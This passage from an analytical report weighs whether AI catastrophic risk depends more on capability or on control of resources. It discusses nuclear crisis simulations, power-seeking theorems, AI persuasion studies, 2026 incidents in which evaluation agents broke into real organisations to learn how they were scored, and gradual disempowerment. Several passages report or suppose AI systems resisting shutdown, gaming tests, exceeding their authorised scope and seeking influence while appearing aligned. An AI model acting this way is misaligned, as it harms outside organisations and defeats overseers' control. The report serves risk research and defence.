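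More recent models went further in a more warlike setting. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. To imitate accidents and disobedience, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew.

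At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of its games in which each model crossed each of three thresholds.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
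| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

All-out war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, once a final nuclear warning and once a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the game's accident rule turned both into all-out war. The random accidents could do this only because the model had already escalated close to that point.

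GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it faced a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a time limit and in 17% of games without one. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games might have judged it a cautious adviser. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

The game's goal may have been misspecified. Payne assumed that the players would care about the security of their states, perhaps with territory or power as proxies, but the code did not specify this goal. Every game had a winner, including those that ended in all-out nuclear war. A player trying to win such a game may do things that no sane government would want, just as a chess player will sacrifice a queen to win. Some players also read in their prompts that the opportunity might not come again, which encourages boldness.

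We therefore can't infer from these results how often the models would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. The simulations had no human players for comparison, although Payne describes an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis. Payne also says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. At most, the simulations show that fluent strategic reasoning doesn't guarantee the caution that Petrov displayed, so much of the protection against catastrophe would have to come from limits on what these systems control.

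### What a modest system would need

Speed matters because the structural argument depends on someone having time to notice a failure. Replit's user could read what the agent had done and restore his data, whereas the proposed laser system would have acted within seconds. But speed alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe. The flash crash took minutes, yet it left surprisingly little permanent damage because exchanges could cancel trades and buyers could return.

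Harm also has to be hard to reverse to count as catastrophic. Deaths are always irreversible, but a 737 MAX crash could kill only the people on board or beneath the plane, and regulators could ground the rest of the fleet after each crash. A catastrophe by Anthropic's 2023 figures would require irreversible harm on a much larger scale before anyone could react. A single mistaken launch of a nuclear weapon would cause that much harm. Most other automated systems would cause it only if a great many of them failed together.

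Suppose ten thousand controllers each run a small town's electricity, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about ten towns lose power every day, which repair crews can learn to manage. If they are identical and the same event makes them all fail, all ten thousand towns lose power at once about every three years. The average number of failures is the same, but when every town fails together, no neighbouring town can send help, and the hospitals all run out of generator fuel at the same time.

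Connections between systems can have a similar effect. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures interact in unforeseen ways because the parts of a complex system depend closely on each other. A minor disruption to a highly optimised supply chain, for example, could spread through the whole chain. People who could contain two failures separately might not be able to contain them when they interact.

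A spare can replace a worn part, but it doesn't protect against a wrong rule, because every copy has the same rule, as with Scharre's identical drones. In 1983, a backup computer running the same software on the same satellite data would have reported the same five missiles.

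## Whether capable systems can obtain resources they were not given

A trading program or a warning satellite can't obtain resources it wasn't given, but a capable agent might. Restrictions on the agent's access would then no longer cap the harm it could do.

To cause a catastrophe this way, a system must try to get resources that nobody meant it to have, and succeed. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether it would try. Other sceptics doubt that intelligence would be enough for it to succeed.

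### Why many goals favour acquisition

Stuart Russell observed that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued for a general version of this idea, known as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to try to stay in operation, keep the same goals and gather resources, because doing so would help them achieve almost any goal.

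Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Some goals, such as doing nothing, don't make resources useful, but they are rare. If most goals do, the exact flaw in a system's goal hardly matters. A system with the goal of reducing recorded outages and one with the goal of shortening phone calls would both benefit from more computers and less interference.

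Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this idea into an argument with six premises. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, that understand fairly well what they could do with more power, and that beat the best people at tasks that bring power today, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Each premise assumes the ones before it:

1. By 2070, developers will be able to build such systems at an affordable price.
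2. They will have good reasons to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power against their designers' wishes will be much harder to make than flawed ones that still look worth using.
4. Some flawed systems will seek power anyway and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of these efforts will together leave nearly all of humanity without power for good.
6. Losing power in this way will be an existential catastrophe.

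In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that all six hold at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

He contrasts such systems with ordinary technology. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but unlike a system that sought power, it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. The accident record is a poor guide to this kind of failure because the software in those accidents wasn't trying to stay in control.

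Carlsmith's definition of an advanced system includes only abilities that bring power. This is reasonable for his purposes, but it means he partly assumes the link between capability and power that proponents of the resource view dispute. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether such systems would want power badly enough, and whether they could get it from people who resisted.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

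Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

In an invented example of the main result, a robot stands in a lobby with two doors. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them forever. Its only goal is to maximize its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters.

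Suppose the four possible endings have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the optimal robot chooses a room in the other 18, or three quarters of them. With a thousand rooms, it would choose shutdown in about one case in a thousand.

The proof starts with any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown best and swaps shutdown's reward with a room's, which makes that room best. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours avoiding it. This holds whatever the four rewards are and however they are drawn, because the proof compares rearrangements of the same numbers.

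Turner and colleagues also define the power an agent has in a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, because the robot can only receive that one state's reward. The power of the corridor is 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three random rewards.

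The theorems apply to much larger environments. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Turner and colleagues show that staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though most reward functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score. They conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if that were physically possible.

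Turner and colleagues' result is significant, but it doesn't show that a capable AI system would seize resources. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking takes power away from others. They also describe an environment in which gaining power would be a detour for most goals.

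The proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking result to many agents that need not be optimal, as long as someone can redirect them towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. These include any agent that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes.

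The word "most" is harder to interpret because the theorems count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. An engineer who wants the robot to accept shutdown can choose one of the six assignments that make shutdown best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. The theorem about consequentialist objectives suggests one reason for this difficulty, though its largest estimates depend on very strong assumptions.

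The theorems' most important limitation for the dispute about resources is that they cover only routes already available to the agent. They are about which of those routes an optimal agent would take, and they don't show that it could gain access to others. They can therefore support the claim that a system would try to acquire resources, but not the claim that it would succeed.

### How much power a system would pursue

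An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people who pursue money are content to earn a salary, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe therefore needs to show that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

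A misspecified goal does not by itself make a system dangerous. In Thorstad's example, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea poses no danger. It would be dangerous if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or cared so much about tea that nothing else could outweigh it. Thorstad doubts that developers will build and deploy systems with flaws this large. He thinks the usual examples of badly learned goals come from very simple systems, and that language models understand morality and instructions much better. When he told GPT-4o to suppose its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

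A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent. GPT-5 could surely have explained what was wrong with cheating on a programming test, but it often cheated in ImpossibleBench. Thorstad's point about degree still holds, because cheating on a test is far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which often seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace notes that gaining power takes effort and resources. She would like some good romance, for example, and controlling the universe would probably help a little, but gaining that control would be extremely difficult. Taking over might be much easier for an AI system than for her. Grace calls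 whether it would be easy enough to be worthwhile for most goals a quantitative question, and the theorems don't answer it.

Whether a system seeks more resources also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. Someone who only wants to win the timed chess game they are playing won't stop to raise money for better training. Grace suspects that companies will have little reason to give systems goals that extend over centuries. She also imagines systems that act like a person who tries to make Walmart profitable but doesn't seize every opportunity to do so. Such a system might plan well and still never consider taking over anything.

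Some philosophers have tested instrumental convergence by imagining agents with random desires. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that such agents would still tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their desires, but he does not include power-seeking among the tendencies his argument supports. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Bales and colleagues object that Gallow's negative results assume desires drawn at random from all possible ones, while training and human intentions will shape the goals of real systems. The same objection can weaken arguments for instrumental convergence, since a claim that is true of most possible goals may be irrelevant to the few that developers actually produce.

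Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis that they will. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, gives it a random goal, and asks which options it would choose. He finds that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that often nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goal.

Suppose a system can take over either a factory or a newspaper. The factory is more useful for making paperclips, and the newspaper for winning an election. Neither gives the system more power for every purpose, so the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't predict which it will choose. The prediction is much easier if the system can take both, or if one option would let it bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute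 or nearly absolute power.

The thesis has the least predictive value when systems choose among small advantages, as current systems mostly do. It would become more useful, and more worrying, if systems came close to gaining overwhelming power. Keeping great power out of a system's reach may therefore weaken its reason to seek power as well as limit its means of doing so.

### Whether intelligence brings power

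People who expect capable systems to succeed often compare humans with chimpanzees. They argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would control ours. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the writer David Chapman attributes human power to accumulated culture rather than better brains. He points out in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Carlsmith also finds the comparison far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

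Grace makes a similar point with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is a person of average intelligence in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has far more power because he can use what millions of other people have discovered and built.

A system somewhat more intelligent than one person is still far less capable than a society. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build an atomic bomb, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it. Intelligence also seems to bring only modest advantages within a society. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

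Grace argues that human ability can vary enough for comparisons between people to be informative. For example, chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

If power comes mainly from society, people can withhold much of it from AI systems by refusing to let them own property, sign contracts or hold office. When a company sells a system's work, the company's owners receive the money. This is one of the best arguments for the resource view, because it explains why a very capable system might still control few resources.

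But Grace recognises that AI systems can probably absorb recorded knowledge and coordinate better than people can. If knowledge and coordination made humans powerful, AI systems may be well placed to become powerful too. They might still lack knowledge that people pick up by working together and never write down.

Bales and colleagues give three reasons why AI systems might obtain power. The systems might be extremely capable at useful tasks, a great many of them might work together, or people might voluntarily delegate power to them because they are useful, in which case the systems would not have acquired it themselves.

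Running many copies of a system could overcome part of Grace's objection. A hundred thousand tireless copies of von Neumann might have replaced much of the workforce that built the bomb, even though one more von Neumann would not have finished it in an afternoon. Software is easy to copy, but running the copies takes computers. A system would need people to supply those computers, or would have to obtain them some other way, before it could run many copies. Computing power is therefore one of the resources most worth guarding.

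### Persuading people to help

A system that can't reach a bank account might talk someone into giving it the password. Grace imagines systems that cannot vote or own property but speak so movingly that people are constantly tempted to give them power. If AI were much better than people at persuasion, limits on its direct access to resources would do less to limit what it controls.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that the outcome depends largely on chance and on the person being persuaded, so skilled people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

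*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the University of Oxford, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, an AI system or a human tried to change a participant's view on a British policy question. Participants were not told which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

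| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

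AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to have come mostly from writing long messages quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. People who control a communication channel could therefore remove much of this advantage by limiting how much a system can write, without making the system less intelligent.

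The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. A system with a wrong goal could therefore persuade people even with false claims.

These experiments changed opinions, but another tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. The researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 first, and others to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence.

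This counts against the idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. But it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which is about people acting against their own interests. In their essay, they had already criticised an earlier test in which participants gave up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often donate to charity voluntarily. A participant may be happy to give away £1 of unexpected money, whereas an employee who gives a password to an unauthorised system probably knows that doing so risks their job.

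The effect on donations also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could not detect an effect of either AI or canvassers. AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This fading would be a problem for a system that needs people's continued cooperation, but not for one that only needs a single password.

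The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger by text. The canvassers could not paste in prepared messages, and they might do better face to face. A finance director who receives an odd request can ask a colleague before acting on it, which no participant in the donation experiment needed to do.

However, a system seeking access may not need to persuade the average person. Suppose only one employee in a thousand would comply with a harmful request. A system that could approach five thousand employees independently would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one who would comply. This assumes that nobody raises the alarm after the first few requests and that the system can contact them all. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms often restrict contact through authentication and verification. The forecast about self-interest remains untested, and even if it is correct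 on average, there could still be a few harmful exceptions.

### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' cyber skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone's permission. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

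METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. This makes the incident unusually good evidence about misspecified goals. The developers wanted a fair measure of the agents' skills, but the agents pursued information about the scoring and harmed a company unconnected to the test.

The incident also bears on Grace's doubts. The agents were seeking information about the evaluation they were in, and this short-term goal was enough to lead to unauthorised access. They coordinated on a large scale although nobody had meant them to communicate. The incident shows that agents can break into systems without having goals that last for years, though they may need such goals to accumulate a great deal of power.

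Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

The three evaluations were misconfigured, so the models might have mistaken real organisations for practice targets. If so, these incidents are weaker evidence about the models' goals than the attack on Hugging Face. They still show that a system can reach resources its developer never meant to expose, and that the developer may take months to discover and disclose the breach.

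AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. It later compared two OpenAI models in a fully simulated environment, as The Next Web reported in September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity.

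Astra is the more capable model, so its higher rate supports the capability view. But completion depends on both willingness and skill. The reported rates are consistent with Sol trying as often as Astra and usually failing, or with Sol rarely trying. If the difference is mostly skill, more capable models from the same developer will tend to do more damage even if their goals stay the same. If it is mostly willingness, a change in training might remove it.

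Two models from one developer also don't establish a trend. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, Sol often cheated, while the judges confirmed no cheating by Astra. Astra therefore isn't simply the less obedient of the two, and a model that becomes more honest in one setting can still become more dangerous in another.

In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite controls meant to prevent it, and OpenAI stopped the run. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

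These cases show that capable agents sometimes seek access nobody gave them and that the barriers around them sometimes fail, which answers one sceptical argument. In Thorstad's terms, breaking into another company to learn about a score is more like robbing a bank than earning a salary. It is still far from an attempt to disempower humanity, and the reported consequences are well below even the SB 53 threshold.

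None of the incidents gave an agent lasting control of large resources. An agent with access to a company's computers does not own them, and people can revoke that access once they discover it. Grace's point about society applies here too. To keep what it had gained, an agent would need money, computers or cooperative people, and would have to hold on to them while others tried to take them back.

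Most of the best-documented cases also come from cyber evaluations, where developers ask agents to attack something. An agent already attacking a practice target is closer to attacking a real one than an agent working on a spreadsheet is. We therefore can't use Astra's 29.2% to estimate how often it would attack someone while doing ordinary work with all its safeguards on.

The delay before people notice may matter more than these percentages. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Those agents were seeking only information about a score, so the extra week was of little use to them. An agent seeking money or computers could have used the week to obtain access that was harder to remove, and its damage potential, in Scharre's sense, would then have grown each day until someone intervened.

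## How capability and resource control combine

Most of the evidence so far comes from varying one factor while holding the other fixed. In practice, AI systems will probably become more capable while people give them control over more resources, perhaps partly because people entrust more to systems that perform well. The effect of each factor on risk may also depend on the level of the other.

### When a goal leaves something out

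In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot that pursues an incomplete goal in a world with limited resources. They begin with King Midas, who wanted gold and wished that everything he touched would turn to it. He starved because his wish made no exception for food.

Their model describes the world as a list of L attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The designer can't list everything people care about, so they give the robot a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until its proxy score is as high as resources allow.

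Under the paper's first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the world would not have settled. This happens even though the proxy does not reward the robot for reducing the omitted attributes themselves.

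That might be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it can't be. Choose any level of human utility, however low. Optimising the incomplete proxy will eventually push people below it if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, if someone changes the world too much in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
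- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The guarantee also requires the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without it, a robot could pursue some incomplete proxy forever while people's utility kept returning to an acceptable level. They also give a simpler test, sufficient under some technical assumptions, which is whether each attribute adds less value per unit of resources as it grows. For example, a tenth hour of video is worth less to a viewer than the first.

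The main example in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is a recommender system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. As the system optimizes the proxy, overall utility rises at first and then falls quickly.

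The four attributes can add up to at most 20, when each is 5. A system that maximises the proxy ends with about 7.1 for each of the two attributes it includes and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. That is a loss of 29%, and further optimisation would not make it worse. The unlimited harm in the theorem therefore comes from the second condition, that an omitted attribute can fall very far. How far it can fall depends on what the system affects. On a single website, the worst outcome for community well-being is perhaps that everyone leaves.

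Skill and access are not separate quantities in this model. The robot can eventually move the world to any feasible state, and it always reaches the best one for its proxy or gets arbitrarily close. One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse limits resource control by preventing the robot from changing the omitted attributes at all. With a suitable proxy, every gain in score is then a real gain for people. This remedy is hard to apply when nobody has a full list of what the proxy omits.

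The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it counts whatever people currently care about most. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't interfere with the updates, and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might waste resources without limit, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. The speed condition is close to Scharre's idea of damage potential. More capable systems make the interference condition harder to meet.

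NeurIPS's summary of the peer reviews for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mentions doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. That concern is fair, because in the paper's model the robot never runs out of time and nobody else acts. But the basic mechanism requires only scarce resources and an objective that omits something people value, and both are common.

### An example with four goods

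An example invented for this report varies capability and resource control separately. People value four goods and have 25 units of each. Total value is the geometric mean of the four amounts (the fourth root of their product), so it starts at 25 and would fall to zero if any good ran out. An AI system's proxy objective counts only two of the goods. The system controls a share f of all resources and has competence c, which ranges from 0 if it acts blindly to 1 if it pursues the proxy perfectly.

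The system turns a fraction fc of each omitted good into one that counts. It also loses some value through error, and loses more if it is less competent or controls more. The resulting value is

25 × √(1 − (fc)²) × (1 − 0.5f(1 − c))

The square root is the effect of pursuing the wrong goal, and the last factor is the effect of error.

| Competence c | Value if the system controls 10% of resources | Value if it controls 90% |
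|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.75 | 13.75 |
| 0.3 | 24.11 | 16.49 |
| 0.6 | 24.46 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 24.87 | 10.90 |

With little control, more competence always helps because the system makes fewer mistakes, and even perfect pursuit of the wrong goal uses up only a tenth of the omitted goods. With a lot of control, value peaks at a competence of about 0.54 and then falls, much as in the Goldilocks' law of Marklund and colleagues. At the extremes, the blind system destroys almost half the value by accident, and the perfect one leaves 2.5 units of each omitted good.

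Suppose a perfectly competent system starts with a tenth of resources and doubles its share each period, whether people give it more or it takes more. Value falls from 24.87 to 24.49, 22.91 and 15.00, then to zero when the system controls everything. The first two doublings together reduce value by about 2 points and the third reduces it by nearly 8, so someone who watched only the total value would get little warning.

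Several of these conclusions depend on the formula for value. If value were the ordinary average of the four goods, turning one good into another wouldn't change it, and value would stay at 25 even if the perfect system controlled everything. The trade-offs would then never get worse, so the first condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem would fail. The collapse to zero requires goods that can't replace each other, such as food and gold.

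The number 0.5 determines how destructive errors are, and nothing in the example justifies it. If it were 0.1, the blind system with 90% of resources would leave a value of 22.75, compared with 10.90 for the perfect system. If it were 1, the blind system would leave 2.50. So the example can't show whether an incapable system or a highly capable one is more dangerous when both control the same share of resources. In reality, that will depend on what the system controls.

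Another reason competence helps at low levels of control is that the four goods start in balance, so the first transfers between them do almost no harm. If the omitted goods were already scarce, even a small transfer could do more harm than the errors that competence avoids.

Finally, the system in the example never produces anything. Value is highest when the system controls nothing, so people have no reason to delegate to it. Real systems help cure diseases and write software, which is why people give them resources.

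### Delegation to systems that perform well

The example treats competence and control as independent. If people give more to better systems, resource control R becomes partly a function of capability C, and the full effect of capability on expected harm H is

dH/dC = ∂H/∂C + (∂H/∂R) × (dR/dC)

The first term is the effect of greater capability when people delegate no more resources than before. The second is the effect of the extra resources that people give a more capable system. In the example, raising competence from 0.6 to 1 while the system controls a tenth of resources increases value from 24.46 to 24.87. If the improvement leads people to hand over half of all resources, value falls to 21.65.

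*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes, in two parts, how this could happen across a whole society. The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error can't show whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly.

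Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Police forces that use it to reduce complaints, for example, may eventually succeed by suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. At first, people notice such problems and repair the proxies. As the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to make the repairs too, and they train that AI on another measurable goal. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Since many people really are getting richer, there may never be general agreement that something has gone wrong.

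The second part adds systems that seek influence. Training selects for systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well because good performance leads people to rely on it. Its scores may therefore look just like those of a system with the intended goal. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thinks it very plausible that it would by default.

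At first these systems gain influence by being useful, for example by running profitable services and giving sensible advice. Sometimes one misbehaves and people deal with it. If people are good at catching small failures, there may be no medium-sized failure to warn them about the larger risk. Eventually so much depends on automation that society couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating.

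This case blurs the difference between delegation and acquisition, because people knowingly hand over every resource but would not do so if they knew the systems' goals. Delegation may also be hard to reverse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compares the systems to 100 billion employees who do nearly all the work. By then people have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

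In this story, capability first gives people a reason to delegate and later makes the delegation hard to undo. Someone who holds the resource view could reply that, for a long period, people could delegate less. Whether they would do so depends on how much they would lose by holding back while others don't.

### Losing influence without a power grab

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that holding back on AI would be too great a disadvantage, and that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks influence. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that these institutions can't function without people.

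| Institution | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers | AI does the work, so most people lose their main source of income |
| The state | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | AI companies supply the revenue, and machines do the administration and policing |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI can create and spread ideas without human followers |

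Labour income has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, people might still live well on investments or government payments, but they would have less say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

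The argument depends on competition. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than a rival that lets AI make decisions about investments and supplies, and may go out of business. States face the same pressure from other states. People who expect AI to take over a profession will also stop training for it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another moves the problem to the institution doing the restraining. Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, for example, but citizens who live on government payments have less leverage over the government than citizens who fund it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and to be less accountable to them.

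The oil comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people will inevitably lose influence. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, although it also continued to tax its citizens heavily. Laws and habits that people establish while they still have leverage may last for some time after that leverage is gone.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stays clearly worse than people at some essential jobs, people will keep some of their leverage. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment would be permanent only if all of these failed for good.

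The argument is also hard to apply to misspecified goals. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions. If a company wants profit and its system maximises profit, the system's goal isn't misspecified, however bad the result is for everyone else. Treating profit as society's poor proxy for serving people doesn't resolve this, because every badly regulated company would then have the same flaw, with or without AI. The argument is therefore more useful for explaining why resource control would grow with capability. A system with a misspecified goal would benefit from the same competition.

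### How much people now let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence about delegation from millions of interactions with AI agents, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, they do so in more than 40%.

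Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That may work well for software, where people can usually undo a mistake, but it would be a poor way to supervise tasks where the harm could happen before anyone can interrupt.

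The longest stretches of unsupervised work are also getting longer. The top 0.1% lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the median was about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, without the jumps after each new release that we would expect if people gave the agent more freedom only when the model improved. Anthropic concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them.

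In the short run, how much people delegate to AI seems to depend on their experience and habits as well as on the models' capability. This is good evidence for part of the resource view, since people could delegate much more next month without any improvement in the models. It also means refusing to build better models wouldn't by itself stop delegation from growing.

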